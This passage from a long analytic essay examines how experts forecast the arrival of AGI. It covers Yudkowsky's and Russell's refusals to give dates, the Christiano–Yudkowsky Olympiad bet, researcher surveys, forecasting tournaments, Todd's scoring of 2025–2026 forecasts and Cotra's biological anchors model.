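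Russell has commented on timing several times. In *Human Compatible*, he called success "quite unlikely" within the next few years. In an interview in Gulf News' *Will AI rule the world?*, he said that at least half a dozen significant steps remained, but that they could come overnight and that some serious researchers expected only five years. When asked at a World Economic Forum meeting when superintelligent AI might arrive, he guessed that it would be within his children's lifetime and stressed that this was off the record. Dihal (2020) recounts in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* that the *Daily Telegraph* ran an article less than two hours later.

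Russell later gave the same estimate openly to the journalist Danny Fortson, who took it to mean the next 70 or 80 years, and added that he was probably wrong. He had also made Fortson agree not to illustrate the interview with a picture of the Terminator. An estimate spanning most of a century is nearly useless as a date, but newspapers can still print it as one, and the uncertainty tends to get lost.

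Russell also thinks people can decide to prepare without knowing the date. He imagines an email from an alien civilisation announcing that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years. People would panic and start preparing at once, without first asking for a more precise arrival time. Yudkowsky borrowed the example for his fire alarm essay.

### Famous surprises are a biased sample

Historians remember Wright's and Rutherford's remarks because events contradicted them so quickly. Experts have surely called many other technologies distant and been right, but people rarely quote those predictions. Suppose experts call a technology distant every time it is distant, and half the time when it is about to arrive. Their calling it distant would still double the odds that it is distant. Wright's and Rutherford's remarks show that experts sometimes miss what is close, but measuring how often requires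 a list of technologies chosen without regard to how surprising their arrival was.

Such a list would include technologies that came late. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, a forum essay, gives the example of driverless cars, which many executives and engineers expected to be widespread long before now. Some companies, including Cruise, have since given up. Yudkowsky can accept this example as another failure to predict timing, because he also says that people announce inventions decades too early. But the example does count against any suggestion that big technologies usually arrive sooner than insiders think.

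Technologies that arrived on schedule fit Yudkowsky's argument less well. In 1988 Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach ten trillion operations a second by 2010, and they did so in 2008, as Yudkowsky notes in a later essay. Moravec was wrong to assume that human-level AI would follow. Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight explains this fairly well, because faster chips came from an industry's steady spending (grind), while AI needed ideas that nobody had yet (insight). Yudkowsky's argument is therefore only as strong as the case that AGI still needs such ideas. If more computing power and better training are enough, predicting AGI may be more like predicting supercomputer speeds than predicting the Wright brothers' flight.

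Fermi is a weak example for a simpler reason. He gave the chain reaction a 10% chance of working, and events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

People can also have the right probabilities and still get no warning. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need twenty more rolls on average, even just before the roll that shows it. The 1 always comes as a surprise, even though 5% was the correct probability for every roll. Similarly, a forecaster might be able to give each year a sensible probability of AGI even if no agreed sign of it ever comes. This is harder than with the die because nobody knows the underlying odds.

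### An estimate that stays private

Yudkowsky returned to timing in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue in which he attacks forecasts that start from the computing power of the human brain. He thinks "AGI eventually" is predictable, because brains show that general intelligence is possible and people keep trying to build it. To explain why the date is not predictable, he uses a joke called "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which says that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even someone who knew that this law was true could not say when the world would end, because they would know the rate $r$ but not the current minimum, and so could not work out $D$.

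He also avoids naming particular years because he considers it "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and he worries that any probabilities he put into words would be "stupider than my intuitions" if he relied on them. He thinks AGI timelines are bad for people's mental health, and that others may cope with them less well than he does. He says he has never tried to produce a median, but admits he must have one implicitly, because his decisions give some futures more weight than others. He also admits that his behaviour suggests a median well before 2050.

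This position is coherent, since a doctor can be good at sensing which patients are in danger but bad at turning that sense into percentages. Hospitals can check a doctor's hunches against what happens to the patients, but nobody, including Yudkowsky, can check a hunch about AGI that he keeps to himself.

Yudkowsky has given some indication of timing. According to Scott Alexander's blog post *Biological Anchors* (2022), he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not altogether seriously. His "well before 2050" looks better now than it did in 2021. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judges that a timeline centred on the 2050s is no longer plausible. Yudkowsky's guess about methods has held up less well. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT, trained with the techniques of 2021, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at about the level he imagined for GPT-4.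 GPT-5 went well beyond GPT-4, but newer training methods supplied part of that gain, so it is hard to call the guess simply right or wrong.

### When the outcome is easier to predict than the date

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. They think it is hard to predict when superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will arrive, but easy to predict that everyone will die if anyone builds it with anything like today's methods. Similarly, an amateur who plays chess against the world champion can be nearly certain of losing without knowing which move will decide the game.

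MIRI's *The Problem* also makes a conditional claim, that smarter-than-human AI would bring an unprecedented catastrophe if someone built it this decade, and gives no probability that anyone will. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They would think such a ban right whether superintelligence was otherwise three years away or thirty, though the timing affects how urgent the ban is.

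Because Yudkowsky, Russell and others name no year, no year that passes without artificial general intelligence can count against them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, make a similar objection to the wider case for doom, that no evidence could prove it wrong. A claim can be true and still be hard to test before the event. But without a dated prediction, a reader has to judge the argument about the outcome on its merits, and most of the dispute over the book is about whether that outcome is easy to predict.

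### If the arguments on both sides are weak

In "Against AGI Timelines" (2023), the essayist Ben Landau-Taylor argues that the history of technology shows nobody can time an invention of this kind. Early spaceflight engineers worked out some designs that later flew and many that nobody has ever built, and they could not tell at the time which would be which. Someone who can't think of any remaining obstacles to AGI may lack the imagination to see them, he argues, so this is no reason to say that AGI is close. He finds the arguments for long timelines just as weak. His objection does not depend on what AGI would do.

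The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes mostly agreed with the essay, but he defended people who give probabilities anyway. A distribution describes what someone believes, and people have beliefs even when they have very little evidence. Byrnes disagrees with anyone who gives AGI more than an 80% chance within ten years, but he would not call that person overconfident for that alone. In his view, a timeline that puts most of the probability more than ten years away is not a default that people need special confidence to reject.

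Yudkowsky similarly argues in his 2021 dialogue that being unsure when AGI will arrive doesn't automatically imply a later date. A forecaster with a very spread-out distribution and a median 50,000 years away may sound modest, but that forecaster is also about 99% sure that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which is a very bold claim.

However, Byrnes's defence of stating a probability gives other people no reason to adopt that probability. If two people with equally thin evidence put the chance of AGI within ten years at 80% and 5%, his argument allows both to say so, but it doesn't help a minister choose between them.

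Landau-Taylor later returned to the subject in *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*. A LessWrong commenter who leans towards long timelines complained that he seemed to reject Bayesian reasoning (holding probabilities and revising them with new evidence) and to demand more proof from one side than the other. The second complaint would be serious if true, because the appeal of his earlier essay was that it treated both sides alike.

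### The time Yudkowsky did give a number

In November 2021 Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI with Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback. Christiano expected progress to be more gradual and easier to extrapolate than Yudkowsky did. They looked for an upcoming event they disagreed about and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems.

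In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would perform well enough for a gold medal at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. He had raised his figures after looking up old problems and the scores needed for medals. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on the question, put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

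An AI gold medal would be twice as likely on Yudkowsky's figure as on Christiano's, so it would double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view. If no AI won gold, the result would favour Christiano's view by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano said beforehand that if an AI won gold, he would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. He would also count the win as some evidence for Yudkowsky's belief that the future is hard to predict, because it would suggest that his own margins of error were too narrow.

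In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Math Olympiad. Their systems solved five of the six problems and failed on the hardest. The terms caused some confusion because Yudkowsky had spoken of AI that existed by the end of 2025. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had said that he meant an AI built before the contest. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

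Yudkowsky's victory was modest, because he had also thought a gold medal unlikely. When Christiano published the forecasts, one commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%, and users of the prediction market had put the chance at 58% before one of them bet it down to 40%. Christiano's forecast is more instructive. He had named a specific feat that he was confident AI would not achieve, which the conference panel was very reluctant to do, and AI achieved it within four years. This gives only some support to Yudkowsky's claim that even well-informed people cannot say much about what AI will be unable to do a few years ahead, because Christiano had said that neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

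A medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is still a narrow achievement. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* warned that even a gold for AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialised mathematics system, might reveal nothing new if the problems suited brute force. The winning systems were general language models, which makes brute force a less likely explanation, but the result doesn't show how far away AGI is.

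The episode also counts against Yudkowsky's reluctance to state numbers. His 16% was a rough guess that he hadn't thought about for long, and giving it did no obvious harm. Because both men had committed to numbers, Christiano had a reason to revise a forecast about 2040 after what happened in 2025. If Yudkowsky had kept his estimate private, Christiano would have had nothing to compare with his own.

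### What each refusal rests on

The people who won't name a year have mostly said something about timing anyway.

| Who | Why they give no year | What they have said about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | Nobody knows how many insights AGI still needs | Confident timing is rarely possible more than a year or two ahead |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | Stated numbers would be worse than his intuitions and could harm people | His behaviour suggests a median well before 2050 |
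| Russell | Nobody can schedule breakthroughs, and preparation should start regardless | Within his children's lifetime, and he is probably wrong |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | The case for stopping does not depend on the date | The date is a hard call |
| Landau-Taylor | History offers no way to time such inventions | The arguments for early and late dates are equally weak |

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, Russell's book and Landau-Taylor's essay all rely on the claim that we don't know how hard the remaining work is. A good way to measure that difficulty would answer them, and several forecasters who give dates believe they have one. It would not answer Yudkowsky's 2021 worry that stating numbers is harmful, because someone could have an excellent estimate and still think it unwise to publish.

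Yudkowsky and Soares would recommend the same policy even if they knew the exact date, and Russell would still want people to start preparing. Declining to name a year works when the decision would be the same for any date. But a student who wants to work on AI safety has to choose between starting now and doing a six-year doctorate, and a foundation has to decide how fast to spend its money. Their better choice depends on when AGI arrives, so they have to guess even if nobody will give them a year.

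## Asking researchers and forecasters, and scoring their answers

People who would never volunteer a date for AGI will often give one when surveyed. Surveys also reach researchers who don't write essays about the future, so the results are less distorted by selection than collections of public predictions. The better surveys repeat their questions over the years and include events expected sooner than AGI, so readers can see how the answers change and how many of the predictions come true.

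### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace, sends its surveys to everyone it can reach who recently published at top AI venues. The 2016 and 2022 surveys each covered two conferences, and the 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views about risk, and AI Impacts paid participants. For each event, respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve through each person's three points, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

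Some respondents get a question about HLMI, which concerns tasks, and others get one about "full automation of labor", which requires machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both versions include an instruction to ignore adoption. The table draws on Grace and colleagues' *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly*.

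| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI by | Even odds of full automation by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years in about fourteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date for full automation came forward by 48 years. In both cases the wait shrank by about a third, from 38 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for full automation. The average wait for the 32 narrower tasks in the surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay, also fell by about a third, from roughly six years in 2022 to four in 2023.

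So the researchers seem to have decided that AI was progressing about one and a half times as fast as they had thought, and shortened all their timelines in proportion. In the earlier formula, they revised $r$ and kept $D$ the same. That may have been a reasonable response to ChatGPT, but the 2047 date still depends on their earlier assumption about the remaining difficulty.

A fourth survey, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their answers in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

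With a response rate of 15%, the sample could be biased, though the biases AI Impacts could measure look small. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply and expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest, so a representative sample would probably give a slightly earlier date. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The wording of the questions is a much bigger problem.

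### Two dates for one event

The 2023 respondents put the feasibility of full automation 69 years after HLMI. It should come no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues don't know why. People who got the full-automation question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or assumed that a job counted as automated only once employers adopted the machines, despite the instruction not to.

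A subtler change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's implied 34, although someone who already had a probability distribution in mind would give consistent answers to both versions. AI Impacts does not know which version is more accurate and gives them equal weight, so its 2047 estimate combines a date of about 2040 from the first version with one of about 2057 from the second.

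A survey's result also depends on how analysts combine the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that analysts have to use judgement when they fit a curve to each response and when they pool the curves. Suppose one researcher is certain that AGI will arrive in 2030, a second is certain of 2060 and a third of 2200. Averaging their probabilities gives a median of 2060, while averaging their dates gives 2097.

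Large surveys are supposed to help because individual errors cancel out when some people guess too early and others too late for unrelated reasons. But a change of wording shifts most people's answers in the same direction, so surveying ten times as many researchers would make the average more precise without removing that bias.

Alexander suspects that many respondents had no estimate until they took the survey. Someone who works on computer vision or robot arms may never have thought about when machines will do everything. His best evidence comes from the 2022 survey, which included tasks AI had already done. A program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and could do five of the listed tasks, which the respondents had put four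 to ten years away.

The 2016 respondents' forecasts had looked much more accurate. When Alexander scored them in 2023, six milestones had come sooner than their median dates and six had come later or were overdue. He thinks both groups gave about three years for tasks that sounded easy, five to ten for moderately hard ones and fifty for hard ones. Those estimates happened to work in 2016, but by 2022 some of the moderately hard tasks were only months away. His theory explains the framing effects well, but it can't fully explain the forecasts, because people who only gave stock answers would not have cut their estimated waits by a third in 2023.

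In her FAQ, Grace calls the answers rough estimates but defends asking for them. She argues that every policy on AI is a bet on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. This is a good reason to run the surveys, but a weaker reason to plan around 2047. A more reliable finding is that AI researchers as a group did not rule out an early date. Their combined 2023 answers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

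### What 76% of researchers doubted

Sceptics often cite a 2025 survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In it, 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The question was about one route to AGI, not its arrival date. Researchers who expected AGI in 2029 after one new idea should have answered "unlikely", as should those who expected it in 2150 or never. People could also reasonably disagree about what counts as a current approach. Developers have since made large gains by expanding reinforcement learning, which one respondent might call scaling and another something new.

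The 76% figure supports the view that $D$ contains something besides more computing power and more data. To conclude that AGI will arrive late, a sceptic also has to argue that the missing part will take a long time to find, and the survey provides no evidence on that.

### Forecasters who argue with each other

If AI researchers have little practice at forecasting, people with a good forecasting record might do better. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. Some were specialists and some were "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

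Months of argument hardly narrowed the disagreement. Participants forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The superforecasters' median was a 1% chance by 2030 and about 20% by 2050. The specialists in the field gave 9% and 46%, though only five of them answered. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored the participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall. Their records therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's forecast for 2050.

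On Metaculus, thousands of users forecast the same questions, and the site gives more weight to those who have been right before. The site needs criteria that a judge can apply, so it defines AGI by a list of tests. When Alexander described its two main AGI questions in 2023, the easier one required a single system that could pass the SAT (the American university entrance test), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one required the system to give expert-level answers on any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both also required the system to pass a Turing test and explain its choices.

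The Metaculus median for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. A system could pass all the tests used to define AGI and still be unable to do most jobs, or it could do most office jobs and fail the tests for lack of a robot hand. The site's record on AI questions is somewhat reassuring. Its forecasts on 56 resolved AI questions beat Laplace's rule of succession, though by a smaller margin than its forecasts on other subjects did.

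Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because several forecasting methods show it. This is partly true, but the methods are less independent than they seem, because everyone who answered a survey, bet on a market or adjusted a model after 2022 had seen ChatGPT.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The eighth round ran in April and May 2026, and the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an unusually precise definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful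 non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

This is an easier target than HLMI because it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than the person. The experts' median date was still 2050, three years later than the 2047 that researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

These dates are conditional, which news reports tend to leave out. LEAP first asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked the experts to assume this would happen and say when. They gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls in the late 2050s. The forecasts are also for when most of the panel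 will agree that AGI exists, which could take years because experts disagree about whether today's systems qualify.

The next two waves covered other subjects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* deals with catastrophes and cybercrime, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* deals with how slow or rapid progress would affect health and incomes.

### Scores for 2025 and 2026

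Nobody can score a forecast without knowing what would make it correct. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report*, which includes grades for the previous year's predictions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that the 2025 edition predicted a boom in shopping by AI agents and set the threshold at 5% of large retailers' online sales. Agents did make purchases, but far too few to reach 5%, so the prediction was graded wrong. The 2026 edition predicts "AGI 2027" without a definition, so at the end of 2027 some readers will call the prediction right and others wrong.

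LEAP's shorter-term questions have definite answers. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Todd writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, so he also had to score his own answers.

Some of the questions concern tests of AI systems. FrontierMath consists of hundreds of original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The research organisation METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of software task the AI completes at a given success rate, here 80%. A task's length is the time human professionals take to do it.

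| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd 23%, averages for all groups lower | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
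| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. In his view, someone who heard them predict something within six months, and expected it in six to eighteen months instead, would have done well. This record is evidence against dismissing their predictions as marketing. They have an interest in sounding optimistic, but they also see unreleased models.

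The time-horizon forecast soon looked too low. When the LEAP survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of December. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasters already had plenty of evidence that they were underestimating progress. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes an earlier group whose median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was exceeded a year early, when OpenAI's o3 scored 24%.

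Not every development came earlier than forecast. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. His median forecast for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also misread how test scores grow. After seeing a score rise from 2% to 4%, he tended to expect a score of 10% to rise to about 12%, when the same trend would take it to 20%. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were better.

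If most forecasters made the first of these mistakes, the five failures in the table are closer to one failure, a wrong belief about the pace of progress, counted several times. The record is then weaker evidence that forecasters are generally incompetent, and weaker evidence that the next surprise will be in the same direction.

### The mathematics problem due in 2054

The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, AI appears to have solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds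 of other open problems.

The earlier surveys make this look worse. In 2023 the forecast wait for the same achievement was 27 years, which points to 2050. A year later, after rapid progress in AI mathematics, the forecast date had slipped by about four years. The two figures look very like Alexander's stock answer for something that sounds hard, though they may reflect different ways of combining answers. When the 2023 respondents named jobs they expected to be among the last that machines could take over, the most common category was computing and mathematics.

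*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Panellists with high forecasts cited AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the FrontierMath benchmark. Those with low forecasts said Millennium problems were a different kind of challenge. One mathematician observed that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career.

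That was a sensible argument, and Todd had believed a version of it. He had expected a larger gap between problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the advance. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

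A median of 2054 is compatible with some chance of success by 2026, and events with a 7% chance do happen. Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight implied that steady effort is predictable and new ideas are not. But in mathematics, at least, developers got the new ideas largely by improving general-purpose systems, which is why the miss matters for AGI. People who expect AGI to be late because it needs insight now have to explain why those insights are harder to get than the mathematical ones.

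### Whether a consistent error can be corrected

If forecasts of AI keep coming true early, they could all be moved earlier, but the size of the correction depends on which past forecasts it is based on. The mathematics respondents expected to wait about 29 years and apparently waited less than two, an error of a factor of about 17. LEAP's experts in mid-2026 put AGI about 24 years away, and dividing that by 17 gives late 2027. Todd predicted in 2025 that FrontierMath would be almost solved in 2030, and it took about a year, so he was off by a factor of four or five. Applying that correction to the LEAP estimate gives 2031 or 2032. The forecasts about GDP and employment needed no correction, and using them as the guide leaves the AGI date at 2050.

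Which of these to use depends on what AGI resembles. LEAP's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Some of that work is like mathematics, with answers that a computer can check and developers can train on. Much of it is harder to check. A manager, for example, may not learn for years whether a decision was good, and may never learn what the alternative would have led to. The tests in Todd's review mostly cover checkable work, because problems with checkable answers make good tests. A forecaster's record on them is therefore fairly good evidence of how fast AI improves at checkable work, but much weaker evidence about the rest.

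The direction of the error hasn't been constant either. The 2016 respondents erred about equally in both directions, so a correction made in 2022 from their record would have changed nothing. Soon afterward, the errors became large and one-sided. Anyone who uses the errors of 2025 and 2026 to correct forecasts for the next ten years is assuming that progress will keep exceeding expectations, even after forecasters have adjusted them.

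Forecasters have adjusted only modestly so far. In mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panel to compare AI's effect on society by 2040 with that of earlier technologies, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank as 7 and electricity as 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had been among the slowest, also gave earlier median dates than the experts for AGI and for a time horizon of eight hours. They expected the eight-hour horizon in 2028, while the experts expected it in 2030.

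The record justifies adjusting forecasts for the next year or two towards faster progress on anything that developers can measure and train for. It justifies a smaller adjustment to the date of AGI, with more uncertainty around that date, because the people who misjudged the pace have never had their assumptions about the remaining difficulty tested. Asking more of them would not test those assumptions, which would require a way to estimate the difficulty without starting from anyone's opinion about the date.

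## Estimating the difficulty from the human brain: the biological anchors report

The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used it to estimate how much computation advanced AI might take, without starting from anyone's opinion about the date. Her draft, usually called the biological anchors report, runs to more than 200 pages and is the fullest attempt so far to estimate $D$ numerically. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky's summary on Cold Takes, reduces the report to two questions: how much would it cost a developer to train a brain-sized AI model for the most difficult work that people do, and when will that be cheap enough for somebody to try?

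Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning a single model that, running in many copies, would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post announcing her report, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the main charts. The report became influential anyway. When Epoch AI asked its staff how much they trusted five models of AI timelines, they gave Cotra's half of the total weight.

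### From a brain to a training run

Cotra began with research by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith on how much computing power would match a brain. A brain has between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a signal crosses each one roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. That makes about $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals a second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations (FLOP) for each signal, which gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second.

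Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took $10^{15}$ FLOP per second as her central estimate for the brain's computation. She multiplied this by ten because she judged the AI designs of 2020 to be less sophisticated than the brain. By her estimate, a transformative model would therefore need about $10^{16}$ FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second.

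Training such a model costs far more than running it for a second. Cotra's formula is

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

Here $F$ is the computation per subjective second and $P$ is the number of weights in the network. $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples that a network of that size needs, with $K$ and $\alpha$ based on theory and on experiments with smaller networks. $H$ is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of data needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word and a few minutes at most for answering customer-service calls. But if the model has to learn how to master new skills, as people do, each example could last weeks or years. Cotra called $H$ her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

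A rough calculation shows how much the training compute depends on the horizon. Cotra expected the model to have about $3\times10^{14}$ weights, and a reader of her later work put her estimate of the training data at 22 trillion examples. With a horizon of one second, training takes $10^{16}\times1\times2.2\times10^{13}$, or about $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP. With a horizon of one day, it takes 86,400 times as much, or about $2\times10^{34}$ FLOP.

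### Six anchors

Cotra did not know the right horizon, so she used three versions of this calculation, with short, medium and long horizons. A fourth version, the genome anchor, assumes a long horizon but gives the model only as many weights as the human genome has bytes.

The other two anchors count computation in nature directly. A brain running at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second performs $10^{24}$ FLOP in 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Cotra thought this far too low for a machine, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. That figure would also have implied that AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, already had about enough computation to be transformative. She raised the median to $10^{28}$. For evolution, she assumed that about $10^{21}$ of our ancestors were alive at any time since the first neurons,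 and that each did as much computing as a nematode worm. The total is about $10^{41}$.

The medians below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors"* (2022), a guide to the report. The weights are Cotra's, though the guide interchanges the weights for the short and long horizons.

| Anchor | Median training compute, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
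| Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 20% |
| Genome | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | $3\times10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The adjustments for inefficient machines have weaker support than they appear to. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026) relays a point by a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had compared machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given almost the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provide little evidence about the AI algorithms of 2020 in particular. Yet Cotra also assumed that algorithms improve by a factor of two every two to three years, which would make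 the right adjustment in 2000 about 250 times the right one in 2020.

### When somebody could afford it

The table assumes the algorithms of 2020. To turn it into dates, Cotra projected three trends. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, until it was a million times lower. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

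Together, the long-run rates multiply effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) by about 2.5 a year. For each year, the report compares the effective compute a developer can afford with the weighted distribution of how much might be needed. If 47% of the distribution lies below the affordable amount, the chance that somebody can afford to train a transformative model by then is 47%.

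That figure is for 2050; the chance was 8% by 2030 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought the early probabilities were probably too high because of obstacles such as regulation, and the later ones probably too low because researchers would have time to find other routes.

One commenter on her announcement compared the report to a climate model and thought everyone's timeline should be a variation on it. Somebody who thinks data is the main shortage, for example, can raise the requirement and slow the rate at which it falls. This helps two people see exactly where they disagree. But people can choose almost any inputs, so the same structure can produce almost any date.

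### How the growth rate sets the date

If effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the wait is

$$\text{years} = \frac{\log_{10}(\text{compute needed}/\text{compute affordable now})}{\log_{10} g}.$$

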